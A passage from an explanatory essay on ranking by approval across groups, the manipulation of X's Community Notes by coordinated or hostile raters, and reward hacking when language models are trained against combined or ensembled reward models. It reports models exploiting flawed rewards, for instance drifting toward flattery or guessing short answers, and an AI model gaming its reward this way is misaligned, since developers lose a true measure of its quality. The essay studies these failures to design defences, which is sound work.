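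The ranking also used predicted approval rather than measured approval. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each post and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. A post qualified if both estimates were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two. This was the minimum rule described earlier, except that one model predicted both groups' reactions. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate these predictions. If the model was wrong about what Republicans value, for instance, the ranking could have promoted posts that only Democrats liked, or that neither group did.

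The null result may therefore mean that posts with real approval from both parties do little to reduce polarisation, or that the model failed to find such posts. Any effect would also have reflected the choice of sources as well as the approval scores, since the pool consisted largely of news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups and elected officials. The late start may have weakened the effect too, as Diverse Approval began on X and Reddit on 5 October and on Facebook on 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey.

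The design avoided the problem that Milli and colleagues found. It replaced political posts with other political posts and kept political posts at 15% or more of the feed, so posts about gardening could not displace posts about the election. It may still have favoured less controversial political subjects.

Even a large fall in polarisation would not have shown that the content was better. People can feel warmer towards their opponents after reading something false, and an accurate report of a politician's misconduct may make them feel colder. Stray and colleagues chose polarisation because they wanted to improve relations between the parties. That is a legitimate aim for a feed, but it differs from accuracy, and a ranking that improves one may not improve the other.

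### Changing whose posts people see

William Brady and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in May 2026 that compared three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive discussion. As described, this ranking did not reward posts for approval from varied audiences, so the experiment is not further evidence for diverse approval, despite the ranking's name.

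The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed. It also gave its users a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did.

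None of this required approval from both sides. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) explains that the feed reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies too much and did not select for a range of political views. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a mixed audience would have been hard to assemble. The experiment suggests that a platform can make its feed less hostile by limiting a small number of very active accounts, without knowing who agrees with whom. When a ranking based on diverse approval also changes the mix of authors, it is therefore harder to credit the approval for any improvement in tone.

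### Evidence from before creators adapt

Almost all the items in these studies came from people who had no reason to seek diverse approval. The news sites that Bhadani and colleagues examined were not competing for a mixed audience to rank higher. Twitter's contributors wrote the notes in the December survey before the company chose the bridging model. Stray and colleagues used posts that already existed and changed the feeds of a few thousand people, too few for politicians or journalists to notice.

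Stray and colleagues expect that platform-wide adoption would reduce polarisation further, partly because creators would then have a reason to make more constructive posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to score well without making their posts any better. The early evidence cannot show which will happen, since Gao and colleagues' proxy scores also looked reliable until optimisation went too far.

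## Can a diverse-approval score be gamed?

Anyone who controls enough accounts can inflate a count of likes, but extra approval from one side raises a diverse-approval score much less. In the earlier example, all 90 raters on the larger side approved item A and all 10 on the smaller side rejected it. If 810 more people from the larger side approve it, the count grows tenfold, but the lowest approval rate in any group stays at 0. In the Community Notes model, with the raters' positions held fixed, the note intercept rises only from 0.46 to 0.48, and the note's position moves from −0.99 to −1.03, even further outside the range that X accepts.

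To raise the score, a manipulator needs approval that appears to come from the other side. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that this is harder to fake than a high volume of approval because it requires some understanding of the raters and how they vote.

### Feigned disagreement

The Community Notes model infers each rater's position from past ratings, so a single group could choose its ratings to make the accounts it controls seem to hold opposing views. If those accounts all approved a note, they would look like opponents agreeing. Any score that learns its groups from behaviour has this weakness, including one based on the clusters in Polis. A project that recruits people by nationality or party avoids it, but must verify that participants are who they say they are.

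Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X's Community Notes staff, measured the problem in simulations on X's public data. For the core algorithm alone, fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The figure was 7.0% when they used only the range of rater positions that their simulated accounts had reached. Most of the notes at risk had middling scores. At most 1% of notes in the lowest-scoring quarter could be lifted over the threshold, and none of those that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

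X has other safeguards that these figures don't include. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and can discard them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which makes it harder to use the same accounts on many notes. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but this does little to stop feigned disagreement, because accounts that pretend to disagree count towards the four.

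The most important defence came out of the study. A group that wants to promote a particular note relies on the fact that contributors can normally rate any note they like. X also solicits ratings by sending contributors notifications and showing them a feed of notes that need help. It now calculates a second score from the solicited ratings alone and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. If a platform asked a random 1% of its raters about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence on the second score. Selvam and colleagues also considered a higher publication threshold and a larger minimum number of ratings, but both would delay good notes along with bad ones.

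Publication provides some protection too. A published note reaches many more people, and their ratings can push a bad one back below the threshold.

All these safeguards need many independent raters. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company in March 2026 to keep Community Notes out of countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. It argued that agreement among contributors may not reliably indicate accuracy where such networks can mobilise many accounts. The board expects AI to make these networks easier to create and run.

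### Suppressing helpful notes

A rule that requires approval from every group also lets any group block an item. Item B had 80% approval on each side, including 8 of the 10 raters on the smaller side. If five more people on the smaller side rate the item and reject it, overall approval falls only from 80% to 76%, but the smaller side's approval falls to 53%, and the minimum score falls with it.

On Community Notes, it is also easier to get a published note removed than to get a pending one published. Laprevotte simulated hostile and supportive ratings using a reconstruction of the core algorithm. In the test, 24.4% of published notes were taken down after one hostile rating each from an established account. Only 4.0% of pending notes rose above the threshold after five supportive ratings each from such accounts. X reduces the risk somewhat by letting some published notes fall slightly below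 the threshold before removing them.

Honest raters can also keep good notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. They then simulated 20,000 notes with ratings as sparse as on X. Even under mild assumptions about bias, 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished. The figure exceeded 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.

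The researchers next added hostile raters, who voted down notes they could see were helpful. These raters did not coordinate, but once they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X tries to exclude people whose ratings often disagree with the final verdicts, and this filter worked well while hostile raters were rare. Above 12%, there were enough of them to change the verdicts, so the filter no longer caught them.

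Coordinated raters who targeted notes from only one side had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. They had almost no effect on notes from the other side. In simulations that varied how polarised the raters were and whether they favoured notes from their own side, the share needed to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

X's data from June 2025 covered 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be almost 140,000 people, and a campaign of that size seems unlikely. But the simulation spread hostile raters at random across the notes, whereas a real group could concentrate on a few, as in Laprevotte's test. Truong and colleagues also cite reports that real contributors have down-rated notes for political reasons.

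A sustained campaign against one side should at least be visible. In the simulation, the published share of targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%. But a platform would notice this only if it knew which side each note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates of that became less accurate under manipulation.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Once the Community Notes model has allowed for generosity and outlook, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving each rater a quality weight q(u):

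predicted rating = μ + i(u) + q(u) × i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The new model gives each rater a weight, which falls if their ratings bear little relation to how helpful the notes seem to be, judging by everyone's ratings. The current model is the special case in which every weight is 1. A strict partisan is very predictable, and so is someone who always clicks "helpful". Goyal and colleagues found that the simpler method of trusting the raters whose behaviour the model predicts best would give more influence to raters with more extreme positions.

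The researchers tested the quality weights on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. They replaced the votes of between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters, so that a third of those chosen voted purely by outlook, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". In a randomly chosen pair of one honest and one corrupted rater, the honest rater had the higher weight between 95.1% and 97.5% of the time. The figure was about 95–97% in fully artificial data where the true quality of every note was known.

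These corrupted raters were fairly easy to detect because their votes were unrelated to the notes' quality. A harder test used raters with established histories who coordinated to vote down good notes from the other side. The new model reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, so most of the damage remained. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could earn a high weight by rating honestly and then exploit it on a few notes. A large enough group could also shift the helpfulness estimates that the model uses to calculate everyone's weight.

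With the weights, the new model also needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current one to estimate a note's score with the same accuracy. This matters because most notes never get enough ratings.

### The price of strictness

Contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. According to Selvam and colleagues, 7.9% of them had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The helpful share has not changed much since. X published about 11% of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

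Many unpublished notes are presumably poor, but some are good. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed one. ISD's *The Trust Consensus Paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* attributes the backlog to disagreement between raters. Disagreement is only part of the explanation, since many notes have strong support from the few people who rated them.

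A low rate of visible notes can result from a lack of proposed notes as well as from strict scoring. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports NewsGuard's count from shortly before the November midterm elections, but some of the unflagged claims may never have had a proposed note.

Requiring agreement also delays notes. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, but most people see a post within the first few hours. Truong and colleagues report that contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, and that the proportion still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

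### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal to judge new notes by X's past decisions is meant to reduce these drawbacks. It lets a note with strong support from both sides qualify with fewer ratings, and extra support never counts against a note. To avoid accepting notes too readily, the rule also requires that a note would still qualify if it received an additional strongly negative rating.

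In a replay of the 857,256 notes, the rule accepted three quarters of those that X had published. It also accepted 35,945 that X had not published, so using it alongside the current system would publish 39.2% more notes.

Laprevotte checked the quality of the added notes with ratings from contributors whom X had asked at random, which the rule had not used. Of their "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings on the added notes, 85.8% were "helpful". This was close to the 86.5% for notes that only X had published, but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Notes that both systems accepted scored 92.0%. If the rule waited two weeks, until X makes a note's status permanent, it would add only 22,351 notes. These would match X's overall standard, but most people would have already seen the posts without them.

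The proposal would make notes harder to suppress but easier to promote, because a note would appear if either the current algorithm or the new rule accepted it. In Laprevotte's simulation, the share of published notes that one established account could take down fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share of pending notes that five such accounts could get published rose from 4.0% to 17.7%.

A stricter version requires a note to qualify even without one of its strongest supporting ratings. This lowers the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it cuts the number of added notes to 19,927 and the typical time saved from 0.9 hours to about ten minutes.

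### Avoiding disputed subjects

Creators can also raise a diverse-approval score without deceiving anyone. A columnist who switches from writing about abortion to writing about gardening may win more approval from both parties. Solicited ratings and quality weights don't prevent this, because the raters really do like the columns. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the target quality. It isn't a problem if the designer wants a pleasant feed, but if the aim is a well-informed public, the score has risen even though the columns have become less useful.

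Ovadya and Thorburn predicted in 2023 that diverse approval might encourage shallow content, such as cat memes. They left open what "bridging-bait" would look like and how much giving bridging more weight would change what people make. Milli and colleagues found that a simple form of bridging can push down links about controversial topics, and ISD's findings suggest that notes about politics face a similar disadvantage. Creators would therefore have a reason to avoid disputed subjects, but neither result shows whether they do. YouTube's longer videos make it likely that some would adapt, but don't show how many or how quickly.

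Notes could shift toward safer topics even if no author changed subject. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note appeared publicly were far more likely to write another. If notes on disputed subjects appear less often, their authors will probably quit more often, and a larger share of notes will come from people who write about safer topics. This is an inference from separate findings, and authors could also quit for other reasons.

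Comparing posts only with others on the same topic would remove the reward for changing the subject, but it would still reward vagueness, since an article on abortion that makes no definite claim gives neither party much to reject.

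## Why should several signals be harder to exploit than one?

Several signals protect against gaming only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If they all overrate vague articles, adding more signals with the same flaw doesn't make vagueness less rewarding. Most real combinations of signals share some mistakes but not others, and some algebra shows how much protection they give.

### Shared and separate error

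Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each signal's score as target quality plus error. In simplified notation, signal j gives an item the score

score(j) = q + e(j)

The designer must first put the scores on a common scale, or the signal with the widest range will dominate the average. Only errors that differ between items affect selection, so a reward model that scores every answer to a question two points too high still ranks those answers correctly.

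Each error has a part c that is the same for all the signals and a part u(j) that belongs to one signal:

e(j) = c + u(j)

Averaging several signals shrinks their separate errors, because some are positive and others negative, but doesn't reduce the error they share. If three reward models share an error of +2 points on a long answer, and their separate errors are +1, 0 and −1, they overrate it by 3, 2 and 1 points, and their average still overrates it by 2.

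Suppose that errors average zero across items, that each signal's error has variance s², and that any two signals' errors have correlation r (here a correlation, not a reward score). The variance of the average of J errors contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of r·s², all divided by J²:

v = s² × (1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

When r = 0, the variance is s²/J, which keeps falling as the designer adds signals. When r = 1, it stays at s². For values of r in between, adding signals lowers the variance towards r·s², the variance of the shared error, but never below it.

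The same formula gives the effective number of signals, which is how many independent ones would do as well:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, four signals are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. For any positive correlation r, the effective number of signals can't exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 it stays below two no matter how many signals are added.

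This is why more admirers from the same audience add so little. If the errors of item A's 90 admirers have a correlation of 0.5, those admirers are equivalent to 1.98 independent raters. Adding the 810 extra admirers from the earlier example raises that to 1.998.

Averaging ratings from people who usually disagree can remove more error than averaging ratings from independent raters. If one side overrates an item for its politics and the other underrates it by the same amount, their errors have a correlation of −1 and cancel in the average. The Community Notes model relies on this cancellation when it estimates a note's helpfulness at the midpoint between the sides. Errors that both sides share, such as belief in the same false rumour, don't cancel. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have no similar tendency to err in opposite directions.

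### What searching does to the errors

Errors that average zero still produce the winner's curse once someone selects the highest score. Afrin and Shihab limit the damage for errors with thin tails, meaning that extreme values are no more of a threat than under a normal distribution with variance v. Under best-of-K selection, the winner's score then exceeds its quality on average by at most

√(2v · ln K)

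The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot be larger than M, the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive number t, exp(t·M) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all the candidates. Thin tails mean that each term in this sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

average of M ≤ (ln K)/t + t·v/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals the limit above. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

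The table applies this to 32 candidates with s = 1. For the last two columns, we assume that quality is also normally distributed, with variance 1, and independent of the errors. The best of the 32 candidates then has a quality of 2.07 on average.

| Signals | Effective number | Variance v | Limit on overrating | Expected overrating | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
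| Four, r = 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Four, r = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Endlessly many, r = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.69 |

The limit is loose. When Afrin and Shihab simulated this model in 120 settings, with 50,000 questions in each, average overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit. The limit is more useful for showing how the size of the search and the number of signals trade off.

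With one signal and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63. With four independent signals, the developer can search 32⁴ candidates, or about a million, before reaching the same limit. If the four signals have a correlation of 0.5, the developer reaches it at only 256 candidates. With an unlimited number of signals at that correlation, the developer reaches it at 1,024, so generating 32 times as many candidates as in the single-signal case cancels the benefit of the ensemble.

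Independent errors like those in the table cannot cause the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured, but errors that depend on quality can. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an extreme case. Suppose a signal is exact for very good and very bad items but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to middling items with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average quality of the selected items back to what it was before selection.

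*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a milder case, in which correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

K* = exp( (m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²) )

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the wrong answers' scores. With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates.

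If all the spread within each group is error, averaging four independent signals halves both standard deviations, which moves the crossover from about 7 candidates to about 3,000. If the signals' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four signals moves it only to about 25, and even an unlimited number would move it only to about 55. Averaging therefore delays the downturn, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how correlated the errors are.

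Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-K selection because the policy changes in response to its scores. The limit on overrating still holds for a search that adapts, but only if, given everything the search has already tried, the errors still average zero and have thin tails. This condition is hard to meet. A policy rewarded for flattery will produce more of it, and if the signals overrate flattery, the errors on the new answers will no longer average zero.

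### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model can fail completely when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose an answer scores above t with probability 1/t³, and the very high scores come from errors. A policy could give answers scoring about 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1. Its KL divergence from the original policy would be roughly p · ln(p/p₀), where p is the new probability of such answers and p₀ is the old one. With p at one in a thousand and p₀ at one in a billion, this is 0.014. If the policy instead gave answers scoring a million once in every million attempts, the gain would be the same, but the KL divergence would be only 0.00003.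 If scores were normally distributed with variance 1, even the first version would require a KL divergence of about 500.

Average quality hardly changes in this example, because almost all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also proved that if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

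Averaging several heavy-tailed signals still gives a heavy-tailed result, because one enormous error can dominate the total. If each of four independent signals has a 1/t³ chance of an error above t, any one of them has a one in a million chance of an error above 100. The average of the four has an error above 100 about once in 16 million items. The chance that all four have errors above 100 on the same item is one in 10²⁴. Requiring every signal therefore protects against rare, enormous errors far better than averaging does, provided that the errors really are independent.

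Heavy tails also make a larger search more dangerous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied errors whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The largest of K such errors grows in proportion to (ln K)^(1/θ). Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 therefore multiplies the largest error by about 1.4 when θ = 2, as with normal errors, and by 4 when θ = 0.5.

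The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked fairly safe in this respect. Their scores were consistent with thin tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. A stronger search might find worse cases.

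Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly thin-tailed on ordinary questions, so they made the tails heavy by raising scores to powers as high as 10. Under the usual KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model then first rose and later collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making any one answer much more likely, kept the score steadier.

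If reward models have thin-tailed errors, heavy tails cannot explain the downturn Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

### Training on an average of reward models

Suppose a developer obtains n reward models independently from the same process, for example by repeating a training run with different random starting points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the true quality achieved by training on the models' average score approaches what training on the average of infinitely many such models would achieve. Their upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many models.

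The proof first shows that training on two similar reward scores leads to similar true quality:

gap in true quality ≤ C × (standard deviation of true quality) × (typical difference between the two scores)

The typical difference here is the square root of the average squared difference over the starting model's answers. The typical difference between the average of n independent models and their common mean is at most σ/√n, where σ is the typical difference between a single model and that mean. Substituting this into the inequality gives the rate.

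The constant C can be very large. If all scores lie between −B and B, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty, the worst case is

C = exp(2B/λ) / λ

With B = 1, this is about 7.4 for λ = 1 and about 109 for λ = 0.5. Keeping the same guarantee after halving the penalty would require more than 200 times as many reward models. The formula gives a worst case, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but it shows why an ensemble large enough for cautious training may be too small for aggressive training.

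If the common mean equals true quality, a large enough ensemble brings the developer as close as desired to the ideal result. Otherwise, as the ensemble grows, training approaches the result of using the biased mean. A thousand reward models trained on the judgements of people fooled by the robotic hand would tend to reward its false grasp too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the theorem to explain "herding", the earlier experimental finding that ensemble members give high scores to the same flawed answers.

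The theorem describes the policy that exactly solves the training objective. In the paper's tests, best-of-K selection came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but the reinforcement learning methods fell well short of it.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Signals can agree because they share the same error. Suppose three AI judges all give one answer 8 points and another 6. The answers may be worth 8 and 6, or they may be worth 5 and 6, with all three judges overrating the first by 3 points because it sounds confident. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which is true by any calculation on the scores alone.

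Afrin and Shihab proved this in general. If you add any function h of the item that averages zero to the target quality and subtract it from every signal's error, every score and every measure of disagreement between the signals stays the same, but the shared error changes.

Disagreement can even point the wrong way. If disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, its expected value is

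D = s² × (1 − r) × (J − 1)/J

The disagreement between signals and the variance v of their averaged error always add up to s², the error variance of each signal. For four signals with s = 1, raising the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.9 reduces disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075 but raises v from 0.25 to 0.925, so the signals agree more while their average gets worse. Low disagreement could also mean that every signal is accurate, and because s is unknown, we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

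Finding an error that the signals share requires an external check, such as a program that verifies a mathematical answer, or further assumptions about how the errors arise. The Community Notes model, for example, assumes that outlook affects ratings along a single dimension. But if raters on both sides make the same mistake, the model still counts it as helpfulness.

Noise in the anchor looks exactly like error that the signals share. If the anchor overrates an item by 2 points, every signal appears to underrate that item by 2 points more than it does. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, but measuring it against an anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626.

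Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this in principle. Measuring the ensemble's error against each anchor and averaging the product of the two results, instead of the square of one, cancelled out the anchors' noise and gave an estimate of 0.623.

Finding two such anchors is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensemble. The two models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions, but there was no exact checker to identify which one.

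Even a good anchor needs a lot of data. On the mathematics problems, where exact answers were available, 80 pairs of answers gave a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error that was too weak to be useful. By the paper's estimate, a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Averaging or requiring every signal

A designer can also require each item to pass every signal separately. If each of three signals passes 10% of bad items, and their mistakes are independent, then 0.1% of bad items pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

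Combining signals helps much less if they share a flaw. Suppose a flaw shared by all three causes half of each signal's mistaken passes. Then 5% of bad items pass every signal because of that flaw. Each signal independently passes about 5.3% of the remaining bad items, so all three pass only about another 0.01% of bad items. The total is about 5%, or 50 times as many as if the mistakes were independent.

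Good items also have to pass every signal. The table assumes that each signal passes 80% of good items and that the signals wrongly reject good items independently of one another.

| Signals required | Good items that pass | Bad items, independent mistakes | Bad items, half of passes from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 11% | almost none | 5.0% |

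If good and bad items are equally common, a single signal lets through 8 good items for every bad one. Requiring three signals with independent mistakes raises that number to 512. With the shared flaw, it is about 12 for two signals and 10 for three, and ten signals do worse than one, at about 2. The number falls after two signals because each new one rejects more good items and almost no more bad ones.

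Requiring two passes out of three is less strict. If the errors are independent, this rule accepts 90% of good items and 2.8% of bad ones. The right choice depends on whether losing a good item is worse than accepting a bad one.

Even a strict rule is easier to beat with repeated attempts. If one bad item in a thousand passes all three signals, and a spammer or a policy tries 1,000 bad items, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the shared flaw, the chance exceeds 50% after only 14 attempts.

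For scores instead of passes, the equivalent of requiring every signal is to take the minimum. All the signals are scoring the same item, so

minimum score = q + c + the smallest u(j)

Taking the minimum leaves the shared error c unchanged, as averaging does. For separate errors, the average is better against ordinary noise, and the minimum is better when a few items can get an enormous score from one signal. With four independent normal errors, the minimum has a variance of about 0.49·s², compared with 0.25·s² for the average, because it discards most of the information in the other three scores. The minimum also lets one faulty signal give a good item a low score, much as one side can block a note.

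### How a sum lets one score pay for another

If the designer adds the scores up, an optimiser can win by exploiting a single signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on each of three signals, for a total of 21. Another answer scores 4, 4 and 14, where the 14 comes from exploiting a flaw in one signal. It wins with a total of 22, despite scoring much lower on the other two. Li and Gao found this weakness in X's engagement score. Under the minimum rule, which counts only an answer's lowest score, the honest answer wins by 7 to 4.

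Reward models are usually trained with no ceiling on the score, which makes such trades easy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each quality. Another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer scores 2.2 above the reference on each quality, while the second scores 0.2 below it on one and 4.6 above it on the other. Both totals are 4.4, so adding the scores ranks the two answers equally.

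Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying gives the balanced answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the lopsided one 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Polis applies the same product rule to the approval rates of groups. The product is the probability that an answer is good in both respects only if, for a given answer, the judgements of the two qualities are independent.

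Their method also gives less reward for raising a score that is already high. Suppose an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the penalty weight is 1. Under training with raw scores, this rise makes the answer 10 times as likely relative to other answers, compared with about 1.01 times with the logarithm. A reward model probably cannot tell such answers apart reliably, so the raw score would give a large reward for a difference that may be noise.

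Adding signals together can fail even when every signal is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied training that rewards both correct answers and short ones. Suppose a model can either guess briefly or work a problem out. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. Working it out gives a short, correct answer 10% of the time and a long answer otherwise, and the long answers are correct 90% of the time. With one point for each reward, guessing earns 1.1 on average and working earns 1.01. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of a common reinforcement learning method, training then shifts the model entirely to guessing from any starting point. Accuracy falls from 91% to 10% while the combined reward rises.

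Reducing the weight on brevity is not a reliable fix. In this model, guessing earns more reward whenever that weight exceeds the success rate of long answers, which is 0.9 here but might be 0.2 on harder problems. Li and colleagues likewise found experimentally that a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed at another.

Requiring both rewards would not help either, because guessing and working would each earn the joint reward 10% of the time, so training would not favor working. Li and colleagues instead count brevity only when the answer is correct, and still give a correct long answer some reward. With the same points as before, working earns 1.01 on average and guessing earns 0.2.

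This was tested on language models learning mathematics and programming. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards replied with just "1", but the correct answer is 4. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when trained on the sum, and 58.1% when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers. With the second method, its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

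This method needs one signal that takes priority over the others. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each signal alone and taking the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that an easily exploited signal quickly shifts the policy towards shortcuts. They selected correctness this way in every setting they evaluated, but the signals in every setting included an exact check or a set of program tests.

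## What happened when similar reward models were combined?

The easiest way to get several reward models is to repeat one training run with different random numbers. Averaging their scores should remove errors caused by chance during training, but not those caused by mistakes in their shared data. Early experiments suggested that this was enough to stop overoptimisation. Later experiments that used human judgements or exact answers instead of a gold model had less encouraging results.

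### Repeating the same training run

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. The researchers borrowed Gao and colleagues' design. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on those labels. The five differed only in the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training examples. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human labellers disagree at least that often.

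They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

penalised score = mean − w × variance

where the variance is taken across the five members and w sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an honest answer gets 4 from every member, and another gets 3 from four members and 9 from a fifth that has a flaw. The flawed answer has the higher mean, 4.2, but the variance of its scores is 5.76, so even with w at 0.1 its penalised score is only 3.6 and the honest answer wins.

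Under best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but the improvement is clear. The minimum and the penalised mean did not overoptimise, and the plain mean did so only with noisy labels.

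Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained a policy of 1.4 billion parameters for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for this purpose. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score.

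Disagreement between the members during training helps explain why the conservative rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the plain mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. A policy trained on the plain mean could drift towards answers that one or two members overrated.

This experiment's setup favoured ensembles. The gold model defined quality, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and the flipped labels were random, so there were no systematic labelling mistakes for all five members to learn.

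### Starting from different pretraining runs

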